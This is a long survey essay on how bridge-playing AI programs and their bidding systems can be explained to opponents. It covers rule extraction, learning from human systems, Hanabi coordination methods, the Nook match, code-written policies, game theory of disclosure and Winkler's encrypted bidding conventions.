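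The experiment shows that a short description can capture most of a complicated decision, but it would leave out a lot as disclosure. Even though the rules treat every bid South might make as the same action, they disagree with the simulation on about one hand in ten. They also cover only one position in one auction, and the work required experts at several stages.

In *Inner-Learning*, Edelkamp (2026) extracted rules from a much larger part of a strong Skat program. The rules describe how the program infers its opponents' cards from the cards they play. Each basic rule states that a certain player can't hold any card in a certain set. Because these rules couldn't express conditions such as "exactly five trumps", Edelkamp added minimum and maximum numbers of cards that a player holds from a group. The rule base grew to 139 rules, including some from an expert's strategy document.

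Edelkamp replayed 1,000 games to compare the rules with the original program, and the two matched on 965. An audit of the differences found three bugs in the original, which the new version corrects. This is a success for someone improving a program, but a disclosure that left out a bug would be wrong, because opponents have a right to know what the program does, not what its programmer intended.

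This extraction was possible because a programmer had written the inferences as code. A self-taught network has no such code. Rong, Qin and An planned to "translate" their network's bidding system into a convention, but no translation seems to have been published. Tian and colleagues published a table of opening bids without violation rates.

According to Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, the first work aimed at disclosing a network's bidding system was *AI Enabled Bridge Bidding Supporting Interactive Visualization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Its software charts a network's predictions of a player's points and suit lengths. In the paper's example, North opens one diamond with 13 points, and a chart shows how many points South's network expects North to have. The researchers compared the charts with the usual human meaning of the bids in one representative auction. This comparison is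 a useful illustration, but the partner's network could be wrong about the bidder's network, and only a test on many hands could show how often.

Sztyber-Betley and colleagues suggest showing opponents representative hands instead of ranges. They trained a network to summarize each hand in eight numbers and use those numbers to predict how many tricks two partners' hands would take. Hands with similar numbers tend to have similar value in play, even if they have few cards in common. A program could use the numbers to pick a few typical examples from thousands of sampled hands. If a bid showed either a weak hand with hearts or a strong balanced hand, the examples could include both. The researchers proposed this use but tested their method on other tasks.

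One of those tasks gives an idea of how closely people follow their own written systems. Seven skilled Polish players chose opening bids for 1,213 random hands, using the Polish Club system. A program that applied the system's rules for points and suit lengths matched their bids on only 81 percent of the 213 hands in the test set. The players also considered features that the rules left out, such as whether the high cards were in the long suits. For example, many players would open one spade with six spades including the ace and king, even though the hand was officially too weak. A self-taught program whose statements were wrong less than 1 percent of the time might therefore describe its opening bids more accurately than most human pairs do.

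## Can a program be built to be explainable from the start?

Developers can avoid some of the work of interpreting a finished network by restricting what the program learns. They can start with an existing written bidding system, or build the policy out of readable rules or code. They would still have to determine what each call means, but they would have a description to work from.

### Learning that starts from a human system

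Lockhart and colleagues wanted a program that could beat WBridge5 and also partner a person. A human partner has to understand what the program's calls mean, so a program that partners people well should also be easier to explain to opponents.

The researchers first trained a network to predict WBridge5's calls, using the million deals WBridge5 had played with the Standard American Yellow Card bidding system. The network predicted 93.9 percent of calls correctly on new deals. If its errors were independent, a pair using it to make five calls per auction would differ from WBridge5 at least once in about 27 percent of auctions. The network was slightly weaker than WBridge5, losing to it by 0.11 IMPs per deal.

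The researchers then added the search described in the previous section, which simulated the rest of the auction after each candidate call and scored the final contracts. The program then shifted its probabilities toward the calls that had scored well:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(V / (t√R))

Here V is a call's total score over the simulated deals, R is the number of deals, and t is a constant that limits how far the results can move the probabilities. Suppose the network gives one call a probability of 80 percent and another 20 percent, and the second scores 50 points more on average over 30 deals. With the training settings, the second call's probability rises to about 38 percent. The match settings allowed up to 1,000 deals and used a smaller t, so the same average advantage would make the program almost certain to choose the second call.

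Training repeated this process, a method called policy iteration. The program used search to bid many deals, a network learned to imitate the improved choices, and the next round of search started from that network. Because each round changed the probabilities only moderately, the bidding system could change gradually but was unlikely to change suddenly.

The loop had two versions. In the "compatible" version, the program's partner in the simulated auctions was always the original imitation of WBridge5. In the "partnership" version, the partner was the latest network, so it changed along with the program.

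A fixed partner discourages private codes. Suppose the search tries opening one heart on a hand with long spades. The fixed partner will reply as though the opener has hearts, the pair will often reach a bad contract, and the search will give the change a low score. The search keeps a change only if it works opposite a partner who still plays Standard American. A partner that was also learning could gradually come to expect spades, so in principle the bid could acquire a new meaning.

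In both versions, the latest network also played as the opponents. The researchers had tried using the imitation of WBridge5 instead, but the resulting programs learned to exploit mistakes that only the imitation made, so they did well against it but not against WBridge5 itself.

The researchers tested each program on 10,000 deals in two ways. In one test, the program replaced one WBridge5 player, and its score showed whether it was a better partner for WBridge5 than another copy of WBridge5. In the other, the program played with a copy of itself against a WBridge5 pair.

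| Program | As WBridge5's partner (IMPs per deal) | With its own copy, against WBridge5 (IMPs per deal) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −0.12 ± 0.05 | −0.11 ± 0.04 |
| Compatible, without search in matches | +0.28 ± 0.06 | +0.36 ± 0.05 |
| Compatible, with search | +0.48 ± 0.06 | +0.56 ± 0.05 |
| Partnership, without search in matches | +0.11 ± 0.06 | +0.57 ± 0.05 |
| Partnership, with search | +0.12 ± 0.07 | +0.85 ± 0.05 |

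Each version did best at the task it had trained for. With search, the partnership version scored 0.29 IMPs per deal more than the compatible version when each played with a copy of itself, but 0.36 fewer when each partnered WBridge5.

#### Is 0.29 IMPs the price of an explainable system?

The gap of 0.29 IMPs doesn't measure how much a program loses by sticking to a system that people understand, because both versions bid in a largely human way. Both started from the same imitation of a human-style program. The partnership version was free to depart from Standard American, but it still worked well as WBridge5's partner.

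The partnership version also trained through 16 updates of the network, compared with six for the compatible version, because the researchers stopped each one when its results seemed to level off. Using search during matches added 0.28 IMPs for the partnership version and 0.20 for the compatible one. Lockhart and colleagues found that search helps most when the simulated partner closely resembles the real one, so part of the gap between the versions may come from a better model of the partner rather than a better bidding system.

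Nobody wrote an explanation of either program's bids or gave one to WBridge5. To measure how much playing strength an explainable bidding system loses, researchers would need to train one pair freely and require another to use a human system, give both the same amount of training, and describe both systems accurately to their opponents.

The programs that beat WBridge5 by the largest margins all began by copying it, so existing results don't suggest that a human starting point makes programs weak. This could change if researchers find better ways to search for new systems, because a program that begins with Standard American may never reach a stronger system that is very different.

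#### A test with a human partner

Lockhart and colleagues also tested the compatible version, without search, as a partner for a human expert. The expert bid 32 deals eight times each, once in each seat with the program as partner and once in each seat with WBridge5. The order was random, so the expert didn't know at the start of a deal which partner they had. The expert was told to bid as they would with an unfamiliar expert playing Standard American, and to repeat their call whenever an identical situation came up.

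The pair scored 0.97 more IMPs per deal with the learned program than with WBridge5. The standard error was 0.76, so the difference could easily be luck. The expert was also one of the researchers, and playing a deal eight times is very different from a normal match.

The expert's comments on the bidding are more useful for disclosure. The expert thought the program followed Standard American and differed from WBridge5 in judgment, not system. It was slightly more aggressive when both sides were bidding, and it tended toward short, direct auctions, which are less likely to go wrong if partners interpret a bid slightly differently.

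The developers of such a program could give opponents an ordinary description of Standard American and a list of differences. They would still have to test the description, since Ben's explanations, which come from the program it imitated, are least reliable in unusual auctions. They would also need to measure what "slightly more aggressive" means, for example by counting how often the program competes with fewer points than the description states.

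The method also needs many auctions in which everyone uses the same conventions. A free program can generate them for Standard American. A less popular system may have neither a program nor a large collection of records, and if the network were trained on auctions from people using different systems, it would learn an inconsistent mix of conventions.

### How Hanabi programs avoid private codes

Researchers who work on the cooperative card game Hanabi also try to stop programs from developing codes that only their own copies understand.

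In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained programs on a large collection of human games to stand in for human partners. Other researchers can test their own programs with these stand-ins on a controlled system, but can't download the stand-ins. The team released only 3,079 human games, to encourage methods that learn human habits from little data. Lockhart and colleagues similarly used WBridge5 as a cheap substitute for a person.

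Other methods need no human games. One, called other-play, shuffles the names of Hanabi's colors for one partner during training. Without the shuffling, two copies of a program might learn to treat a hint about red as meaning "discard your oldest card". That convention fails when one player's red may be the other's blue, so the copies learn only conventions that don't depend on a particular color.

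This would be difficult to apply to bridge because a program can't rename the suits without changing the game. Spades outrank hearts, and earning the game bonus takes 10 tricks in spades but 11 in diamonds.

Another method, off-belief learning, has the program interpret its partner's past actions as if the partner had followed a simple fixed policy, such as picking legal moves at random. Hanabi's rules require hints to be true, so even a random hint that a card is red shows that it is red. The program learns to rely on this literal information instead of a private code.

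Bridge has no such rule. A player may bid one spade with any hand, and if they choose bids at random, the bid reveals nothing about their spades. Developers could start from a slightly more complex policy, such as bidding the longest suit, and let the program build on that. The resulting system might be fairly natural and easy to describe, but the developers would have supplied the basic meaning of its bids themselves, much as Lockhart and colleagues did by starting with Standard American.

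### Rules that people write

For a program such as GIB, programmers write a description of the bidding first, and the program follows it. *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2001) describes a database of about 3,000 bidding rules, which later grew to more than three times that size. Q-Plus Bridge had 2,500 rules, which took up 40,000 lines in a specialized language, and Meadowlark Bridge had about 7,300. Programmers had to write these rules by hand and correct them whenever a match revealed a mistake.

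Rules often allow more than one reasonable bid on the same hand. Ginsberg reports that human experts settle close decisions by imagining how the auction and play would continue after each bid. GIB's simulations work similarly, using the program's own rules to predict the rest of the bidding. Lockhart and colleagues based their search on this method, known as Borel simulation after the first player to describe it.

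Faults in the rules can make these predictions misleading. If the rules are a little too cautious, GIB predicts that its partner will bid cautiously, so it bids more to compensate. But the partner is running the same simulation and also bids more, so together they bid too high.

A missing rule can do more damage. If the database contains a foolish reply to seven diamonds, a program that only follows its rules will rarely be affected, since the bid hardly ever comes up. But GIB may bid seven diamonds often because the opponents in its simulation make that foolish reply, even though real opponents wouldn't.

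Ginsberg used several remedies. Developers could look at GIB's strange bids to find gaps in the rules, though this was slow. GIB could also flag a bid when a simulation predicted a terrible result for the opponents, but a good disruptive bid leads to the same prediction. The developers could also restrict GIB to calls close to those its database suggested.

The last remedy is much like the cap on deviations that a Bridge Base Online player requested in 2018 to make GIB's descriptions more reliable. Ginsberg wanted the remedy to protect GIB from errors in its rules. In such cases, a program that keeps close to its announced method may both bid better and be easier to explain.

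GIB's bidding was strong for its time. In two contests, programs bid 20 difficult deals that experts had already played, and a score of zero matched the average expert result. GIB scored +2 IMPs in 1998 and +9 in 2000, while the next best program scored −35 and −2. Ginsberg estimated that luck alone could easily move a score by 25 IMPs over 20 deals, and concluded that GIB still didn't bid as well as an expert.

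Ginsberg's tests of card play also suggest that readable meanings help an opponent. GIB solved 100 of 180 problems in a commercial program that teaches declarer play. It solved 116 when he gave it more time, a larger sample of deals and handwritten explanations of the opponents' bids and opening leads. He thought each change contributed about equally, so the explanations would account for around five of the 16 extra problems.

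Rules can even improve a program that already plays well. The Skat program won 85.84 percent of its self-play games with the rules that Edelkamp extracted and extended, compared with 84.65 percent for the original program. Part of the gain came from the human expert's rules, and a separate search still decides which card to play.

### Rules learned from examples

Writing thousands of rules takes years, so researchers have tried to have programs learn them instead. In *The Game of Bridge*, Legras, Rouveirol and Ventos (2018) argued that bridge is especially suited to this because players have to explain their calls. They thought programs remained far behind the best players for two reasons, the hidden cards and this duty to explain.

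The researchers chose a decision that experts find hard to explain. Standard American normally requires at least 12 points to open one of a suit, but experts open some hands with 11. Four players, each among the best 100 in their country, decided whether to open or pass on sets of roughly 800 to 1,200 such hands.

The experts weren't consistent. One of them went through the same 1,222 hands twice, several months apart, and made the same decision on only 88.3 percent of them. This expert opened 56 percent of the hands the first time and 48 percent the second. A model that predicted every decision correctly would therefore have had to reproduce the expert's inconsistencies.

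The researchers used inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that searches for logical rules. It needs examples with known answers and definitions of the concepts that the rules may use. One of their two learning programs, Aleph, picks a hand that the expert opened but no existing rule covers. It then looks for a rule that covers this hand and many others the expert opened, but few that the expert passed. Since even experts contradict themselves, the researchers allowed each rule to be wrong on up to five hands.

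The choice of concepts was essential. When the software could refer only to individual cards, its rules predicted the decisions poorly. The researchers showed early results to the experts, who suggested better concepts, such as the shape of the hand or a king and queen together in a long suit. With these, accuracy rose to about 82 percent.

How good that figure is depends on the expert. One opened 77 percent of the hands, so the rule "always open" would have done nearly as well. For the expert who opened 48 percent on the second attempt, "always pass" would have been right only 52 percent of the time, so 82 percent was a large improvement. It was also fairly close to the 88 percent of hands on which that expert repeated their own earlier decision.

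Aleph produced 12 rules in one experiment, and the experts rated three of them as excellent:

| Open with 11 points if | Hands the expert opened | Hands the expert passed |
|---|---|---|
| You have at least six cards in any suit | 162 | 1 |
| You are third to call and have a "good" hand | 68 | 3 |
| You are fourth to call and have at least four spades | 42 | 4 |

The last of these is a special case of the "rule of 15", which bridge players already knew. Under that rule, the fourth player opens if their points and number of spades add up to at least 15. Aleph had found the special case without being told the rule. But the experts thought the other nine rules were uninformative, and two of them ridiculous.

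The other learning program, which builds decision trees, was better at describing one expert's overall approach. The expert had been unable to explain clearly how they made these decisions, but they accepted all but one of the tree's rules and said the whole tree fitted how they thought about the problem.

#### Does readability cost accuracy?

The later experiment by Ventos and colleagues, on whether to bid over a doubled four spades, was a small test of this. Besides readable trees and rules, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is very hard to interpret. It had 100 trees averaging 242 nodes each, and it agreed with the simulation on 86.8 percent of new hands. The best readable model, a single tree with about 22 nodes, agreed on 89.8 percent.

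The readable tree had an advantage because it could use bridge concepts such as suit lengths, while the forest had a simpler description of the hand. The result suggests that good concepts can matter more than a complicated model, at least for one decision and fewer than 1,000 examples. It doesn't show that readable models are better in general.

The concepts also made the results more stable. After experts rewrote one tree as five rules, the researchers restricted the software to the concepts in those rules and trained it again with a different method. Experts translated the new model into words, and it closely resembled the first one. For example, South needed at least 16 points to bid under the earlier rules and at least 14 under the new ones.

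If a developer uses a tree like this only to describe a more complicated program, every disagreement between the two is an error in the explanation. If the program bids by the tree itself, the explanation can't be wrong in this way, and the disagreements become bidding decisions that may or may not lose points. Ventos and colleagues didn't measure this loss in IMPs. It could be small if most of the disagreements were on close decisions.

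A program that bids by its rules would still have to translate them into an explanation of what each bid means. The models of 11-point openings averaged about 22 rules per expert for that single decision. An opponent who asks about an opening bid wants a summary of those rules, such as that the bid may be made with 11 points, usually with a six-card suit.

### Nook

The best-known attempt to combine learning with readable reasoning is Nook, from the French company NukkAI. Jean-Baptiste Fantun and Véronique Ventos, who each worked on at least the later of the two bidding experiments above, founded NukkAI in 2018. In March 2022, Nook competed against eight world champions in Paris.

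The match covered only declarer play. Each champion played 100 deals in sets of ten, making 800 deals and 80 sets in total. The contract was always three notrump, and the auction revealed almost nothing about the other hands. The champions played against two robots, and Nook then played the same deals against the same robots.

Nook scored higher in 67 of the 80 sets. If it had been no better than the champions at this task, it would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning so many. The robots had won computer competitions, but Brogan writes in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* that they had never come close to human champions.

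#### How it chose its cards

NukkAI didn't publish the details of Nook's design. *Bridge to Explainable AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, guesses at them from press reports and NukkAI's research papers. In its account, experts first listed types of situation, defined by features such as suit lengths and high cards. For each type, the developers generated deals and had a solver play them with all four hands visible. They then trained a neural network to copy the solver's choices without seeing the hidden cards.

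Nook probably relied on these networks for the first few tricks, when there were too many possible deals to search. After that, it estimated the chance that each of its cards would win the current trick, and used random deals to estimate how many tricks it could win later. It combined the two estimates to choose a card.

The first of these estimates came from probabilistic logic programming, which attaches probabilities to logical rules. For instance, a rule might assign a 70 percent chance that a defender who leads a low card has a high card in that suit. The software combines many such rules to calculate where the missing cards are likely to be. A developer can read the rules and trace which of them led to a conclusion. Li, Thépaut and Ventos (2020), in *Reducing incompleteness in the game of Bridge using PLP*, had used the technique to model part of the card play.

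The random deals have a known weakness, which Ginsberg illustrated with a declarer who has to find a missing queen. One line of play works if West has the queen, another works if East has it, a third postpones the guess, and a fourth always works. Each simulated deal reveals the queen's location to the solver, so postponing the guess seems to succeed every time, and the simulation rates the third line as highly as the fourth. A program could report this calculation faithfully even though the rating is wrong.

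Cazenave and Ventos's *The αµ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* presents a search method for card play that can solve the last part of a deal exactly and give approximate answers earlier. It isn't clear whether Nook used it.

#### What it could explain

Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London, whose group developed the learning approach behind Nook, told Brogan that such a "white box" system uses "logic and probabilities just like a human" and can explain its decisions. Brogan's article gives no example of an explanation from the match. If the guess about Nook's design is right, Muggleton's description fits the later tricks better than the first few, when a neural network chose the cards.

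The match also didn't involve the kind of explanation that bridge requires. Declarer plays their own cards and their partner's, so they have nobody to send messages to. Opponents have no right to hear why declarer played a card.

Noam Brown, then a researcher at Meta, criticized the headlines about the match. *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games* (Vanian, 2022) quotes him objecting that Nook didn't bid, which he called the hardest part of bridge, and didn't play with humans. He thought adaptable people were much harder to play with than a fixed program. Nook also never had to defend, which requires two partners to cooperate through the cards they play.

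An opponent that always plays the same way can give away a lot of information. Suppose four cards are missing from a suit, including the queen and jack, and the defender on declarer's right plays the queen on the first round. If a defender with both cards would play either one at random, the odds are about two to one that the queen was alone. If the defender is a robot that always plays the queen from queen and jack, the odds are about even. If that robot plays the jack, declarer can be sure that it doesn't have the queen.

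If Nook had learned such habits in training, it would have had more information about the robots' methods than the champions did. The tests against WBridge5 have a similar problem. A fair comparison would give the champions a description of how the robots defend, or use opponents that neither side had studied.

#### NukkAI after the match

Brogan reported in 2022 that NukkAI's researchers would apply the same approach to bidding next, which would test how well it could explain calls to other players. No bidding program built this way seems to have appeared.

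NukkAI has since moved into other work. The Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Jean-Baptiste Fantun*, lists two products, one for planning operations and one for combining different kinds of data, along with contracts in transport, logistics and defense. The investor Aleph's page, *NukkAI*, also mentions aviation and describes NukkAI as the first AI "to beat the world champion in Bridge", which is true only of declarer play in the Paris format.

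### Policies written as code

A policy can also be an ordinary computer program. Language models can now write such programs and improve them after seeing how they perform, which removes much of the labor that GIB's database required. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), a language model wrote Python policies for Atari video games and revised them using records of play and written feedback. The programs remained readable and reached what the paper calls competitive performance.

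In games with opponents, a policy may do well against one opponent and badly against another, so researchers often build up a collection of policies, adding one at a time that does well against those already found. Each new policy is usually a neural network, but in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes it as code. The model receives the rules of the game and the opponents' code, or a summary of how they behave, and writes a program to beat them. The researchers can also ask it for comments and a description of the intended strategy.

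*PolicyEvolve* (2025) uses a similar collection for games with several players. The language model reads the three best recent programs and explanations of how they work, then writes a new one. The new program joins the main collection only after it wins more than 60 percent of its games against the programs already in it.

These methods seem to produce somewhat weaker play, though few direct comparisons exist. *AutoHarness* (2026) describes a test on 16 one-player text games, in which the small language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a complete policy in code for each game, with up to 256 rounds of revision. The finished code did better than GPT-5.2, a much larger model that reasoned about every move, in three games, equally well in eight and worse in five. The code cost almost nothing to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning cost about $640.

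Two-player games were much harder to capture in code. A good policy has to allow for what the opponent may do, which often requires search during play. The search code can be readable too, but its choices depend on thousands of simulated continuations that a reader can't see in the code. Bridge adds a partner and hidden cards. In the earlier attempt to develop bridge algorithms with language models, even the program with search lost heavily to WBridge5. Both experiments used language models that have since been surpassed, so newer ones may do much better.

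Code that needs no search is fast to test, even on rare auctions, which helps with disclosure. Developers should base the convention card on those tests, not on the comments in the code. A developer may write in a comment that an opening bid shows at least five hearts, while an exception further down in the program allows four.

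## What does disclosure do to the best strategy?

Explaining a program's bids takes work, and it may also lose the program points, because opponents who understand a method can play better against it. In games between two individuals, disclosure can be harmless, because a player with the best possible strategy can announce it in advance and do just as well. Bridge partners don't have this guarantee, because they may do better if they share a secret.

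### Announcing a strategy in a two-player game

In matching pennies, Anna and Tom each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then show it. Anna wins 1 from Tom if the coins match, and he wins 1 from her if they don't.

If Anna picks heads or tails at random with equal chances, she breaks even on average whatever Tom does, so he gains nothing if she tells him her method beforehand. But if she announces that she will play heads 60 percent of the time, Tom can play tails every round. In 60 percent of rounds he wins 1, and in the other 40 percent he loses 1, for an average profit of 0.2 a round.

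Anna can reveal the probabilities but not the result of each random draw. If Tom knew which side she had picked, he would win every round.

A strategy that chooses actions at random with fixed probabilities is a mixed strategy. In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved a theorem about all finite two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> V(x, y) = min<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> V(x, y)

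Here x is Anna's mixed strategy, y is Tom's, and V is her average winnings. On the left, Anna announces her strategy first and Tom chooses his best reply. On the right, Tom announces first. The two sides are equal, so going first doesn't reduce either player's average winnings if they announce an optimal strategy.

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) came very close to such a strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They put it online, where anyone can look up how often it bets with a given hand. An opponent who knew all its probabilities and replied perfectly would still win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand on average.

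The theorem applies only to the result that a player can guarantee. A player with a secret strategy may win more than that from an opponent who misjudges it, as some self-taught bridge programs may have done against WBridge5. Disclosure removes that extra gain. It can also hurt a player whose strategy, like Anna's 60/40 plan, isn't optimal. No one has calculated an optimal bidding system for bridge, because the game is far too large.

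### Why two partners aren't one player

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern described bridge as a game between two players, each of whom acts through two representatives. A player's two representatives can't see each other's cards, so the player benefits when they share information. A poker player, by contrast, wants to withhold information or mislead. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered it fair for partners to agree before play on what a bid would show, but they considered it cheating to convey the same information by tapping on the table.

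A small game shows why the two representatives matter. Two partners each choose heads or tails without conferring, and an opponent names one side. The partners win 1 if they made the same choice and the opponent named the other side. Otherwise they win nothing.

If both partners can see a coin toss that the opponent can't, they can both follow it. Their choices then always match, and the opponent names the wrong side half the time, so the partners win an average of 0.5 per round. If each partner tosses a separate coin, their choices match only half the time, and their average falls to 0.25. No other pair of independent probabilities guarantees a higher average.

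Suppose that the opponent has to announce a strategy first. The opponent's best plan is to name each side half the time, but the partners can then both choose heads and win 0.5 a round, compared with 0.25 if they announce first. Von Neumann's equation therefore doesn't hold for partners who have to randomize separately, and disclosure can halve their winnings.

A secret agreement would recover the loss. The partners could toss a coin in private before the game and agree to choose whichever side came up. In a single round, the opponent could not know which side it was. A private bidding system can help bridge partners in the same way, regardless of how well its bids describe their cards.

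*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) analyzed the most a team can guarantee when its members randomize separately. If they can instead draw a complete joint plan at random before the game and keep it secret, the team is effectively a single player again and von Neumann's theorem applies. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) compared these two situations with a third in which teammates can also communicate privately during play. The loss from separate randomizing varies from game to game, so the figures for the coin game can't be used to estimate the loss in bridge.

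#### Secrets from outside the deal

Law 40 forbids bridge partners to bring a shared secret to the table, because the information in a call must come from the current deal. In *Encrypted bidding*, a thread on Bridge Base Online's forum, fromageGB (2018) gave a deliberately silly example of such a secret. The meaning of a bid would depend on whether the pair had played the first deal of the previous round as declarer, which the current opponents wouldn't know because they were at another table then.

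An earlier thread with the same title, started by DinDIP (2010), discusses a code based on how many tricks a pair has taken so far in the session. One player thought this might be legal, since the number isn't an agreement between the partners. Another replied, "That's not encryption, it's non-disclosure." On that view, a pair using the code would have to tell its opponents the number.

But the partners' cards do belong to the current deal, and each partner can use their own cards to infer things about the other's hand that the opponents can't. This is enough to create a shared secret during the auction.

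### Making a secret from the cards

The mathematician Peter Winkler worked out how to do this in a series of magazine articles in 1981. *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence* starts with three players who each get one card from the king, queen and jack of spades. Player A wants to tell player B the answer to a yes-or-no question, but player C hears everything they say.

Suppose C reveals the jack. A can then say, in effect, "The answer is yes if I have the king and no if I have the queen." B has one of those two cards and so knows which one A has, but C can't tell. The key to this coded message, meaning the information needed to read it, is which partner holds the king.

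If C doesn't reveal anything, A and B can try to create a key themselves. A, who holds the king, says, "I hold either the king or the queen." If B has the queen, B replies, "So do I", and the two share a key. If B has the jack, B says so, and A doesn't send the message. The attempt succeeds half the time.

Fischer, Paterson and Rackoff (1990), in *Secret Bit Transmission Using a Random Deal of Cards*, proved that no method can succeed every time with three cards. They reasoned that if C can't learn the answer, any conversation that can occur when the answer is "yes" must also be possible when it is "no". A "yes" deal and a "no" deal that lead to the same conversation can be combined into a third deal, in which A has the card and answer from the "no" deal and B has the card from the "yes" deal. A and B would talk exactly as before, because each sees only their own card. B would therefore conclude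 "yes" when the answer was "no".

The method can avoid this mistake only if the combined deal is impossible because A and B would have the same card. It therefore needs at least as many impossible combinations as possible ones. With three cards, there are six possible combinations but only three impossible ones.

Bridge hands are much larger. If two players drew 13 cards each from separate packs, they would have at least one card in common about 99 percent of the time. Impossible combinations therefore far outnumber possible ones, and this proof doesn't rule out a method that always works.

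Fischer and colleagues describe a simple way for partners to find a key. One partner, Alice, names two cards, one she has and one she doesn't, without saying which is which. If her partner, Bob, has the other card, he says so. Both partners now know who has the higher card, but the opponents know only that each partner has one of the two. If Bob doesn't have the card, they set both cards aside and Alice tries again with another pair. With bridge hands, she would run out of cards before finding a key in only about one in 780 deals.

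Once they have a key, Alice can send one secret answer. She announces the true answer if she has the lower card and the opposite if she has the higher card. The opponents consider both cases equally likely, so they learn nothing about the answer from her announcement. Cryptographers call such a key a one-time pad because using it for a second message could reveal information about the first.

Fischer and Wright developed a more elaborate method in *An Efficient Protocol for Unconditionally Secure Secret Key Exchange*. With bridge hands, Alice would first divide the pack into 13 groups of four cards, with one of her own in each. Bob would say how many of his cards were in each group, and they would drop the groups where he had none. They would then split and combine the remaining groups until they had at least one pair made up of one card from each partner's hand. According to their formula,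 two 13-card hands yield at least one secret yes-or-no answer, however the cards lie and however much computing power the opponents have.

These methods assume that partners can talk as much as they like. In a bridge auction, they would have to use bids to find a key, and every bid would push them toward a higher contract. Winkler therefore looked for bids that were useful anyway and could also establish a key.

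### An encrypted raise

The simplest of Winkler's conventions applies after an opening bid of one heart or one spade. A reply of three notrump is a strong raise that promises either the ace or the king of trumps, but not both. This helps the opener judge whether to try for a slam, a contract for 12 or 13 tricks.

An opener who is interested in a slam next bids another suit. This bid normally shows a "control", a holding such as an ace or king that prevents the opponents from taking the first two tricks in that suit. In Winkler's convention, the bid shows a control if the opener has the king of trumps, but denies one if the opener has the ace. The opener's later bids have their normal meanings.

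Suppose the auction goes one spade, three notrump, four diamonds, four spades. An opponent who asks about four diamonds would hear that it shows "either the king of spades and a diamond control, or the ace of spades and no diamond control". The opener's partner can tell which it is because they have the other top spade, but the opponent who has to lead can't.

Winkler gives two pairs of hands that fit this auction. In one, the opener has the ace of spades, and the partnership's diamonds are very weak, with the jack and nine opposite the queen and five. In the other, the opener has the king of spades, and the weak suit is hearts. The defenders can take the first two tricks if they lead the weak suit. If they lead the other red suit, declarer may be able to discard cards from the weak suit before the defenders can win tricks in it.

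Encryption gains nothing if the leader guesses right. It can't be used if the opener has neither the ace nor the king of trumps, because there is then no key, and the opener has to use other bids. Part of the convention's value is unrelated to secrecy, because knowing where the top trumps are makes slam bidding easier.

In the second part of the series, Winkler applies the same idea to contracts in notrump. A player who raises their partner's one diamond to two diamonds promises the ace or king of diamonds. An opener with the king next bids a suit in which they can stop the opponents from taking a long run of tricks, while an opener with the ace bids one in which they can't. The partners can then check whether three notrump is safe without telling the opponents which suit to attack.

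The most extreme version, "system encryption", uses two completely different convention cards. After an artificial one-club opening, a one-heart response shows one of the two minor-suit aces. If the opener has the other ace, they make any rebid except one notrump. The partners then use the first card if the responder has the ace of diamonds, and the second if the responder has the ace of clubs. The opponents can read both cards but don't know which applies.

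Winkler thought that nobody could take such extreme measures seriously in 1981. People would find it very hard to remember two full systems and switch between them, but a program could do it easily.

Even simpler encryption seems to have limited practical value. An English player who had tried it reported in the thread DinDIP started that, under the other system regulations, he and his partner seldom had a shared key.

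### What the regulators ban

Encryption is easier in defense than in the auction. A defender can signal whether they like a suit by playing a high or low card. A high card is encouraging in the standard method and discouraging in the "upside-down" method. Suppose declarer has shown exactly five spades and dummy has three. The defenders have the other five, so each can work out how many the other has, while declarer knows only the total.

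The defenders could agree that whoever has more spades will signal in the standard way, while the other signals upside down. Even if they explained this rule fully, declarer wouldn't know how to read either defender's signals. ACBL (2025) gives this agreement as an example of an encrypted signal, which its convention charts ban at every level of play.

The world and European federations have similar bans, but none of the three texts has a rule about encrypted bidding:

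| Regulations | Encrypted signals | Encrypted bidding |
|---|---|---|
| American Contract Bridge League, June 2025 | Ban | No specific rule |
| World Bridge Federation, 2023 edition | Ban | No specific rule |
| European Bridge League, April 2026 | Ban | No specific rule |

WBF (2023) and EBL (2026) both describe the offense as hiding a signal's message from declarer with "some key available only to the defenders". WBF (2000) used almost the same wording, so regulators have had plenty of time to extend the ban to bidding. The WBF now uses a 2024 edition of its policy.

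Winkler's raise appears legal even on the American league's most restrictive chart, which covers events for less experienced players. That chart allows artificial jump raises of a natural opening bid and all calls from the opener's second turn onward, which is when the encrypted bid comes. A committee might still object, but the chart's text gives no obvious grounds to.

In a 2010 reply to DinDIP, the English tournament director David Stevenson was certain that encrypted bidding was legal in England and Wales, and guessed that it was legal in most of the world. He was less sure about North America, although he couldn't recall any rule against it there. However, Fischer and colleagues reported in 1990 that one of Winkler's conventions had been refused for tournament play in Great Britain.

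Some encrypted bids break other rules. In Winkler's short story *My Night at the Cryppie Club*, a player opens one heart, possibly as a bluff, and their partner's reply shows the ace or king of hearts. The opener's next bid then reveals a bluff if the opener has the ace of hearts, but is genuine if the opener has the king. The American league's two charts for stronger events ban "psychic controls", bids that show a partner that an earlier bid was a bluff.

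### Is it fair?

The narrator of Winkler's story loses to one encrypted auction after another. In the last one, an opponent explains that a bid of three spades is competitive with the ace of spades and otherwise invites game. The narrator demands to know which it is, and eventually gets thrown out of the club. Earlier, the narrator's partner had defended these conventions by arguing that opponents have no right to know what players deduce from their own hands.

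Ordinary bidding supports this defense. If a player with three aces asks how many aces their partner has and the answer is one, the player knows which ace it is but doesn't have to tell the opponents. An encrypted bid satisfies the same rule, since partner and opponents receive the same description.

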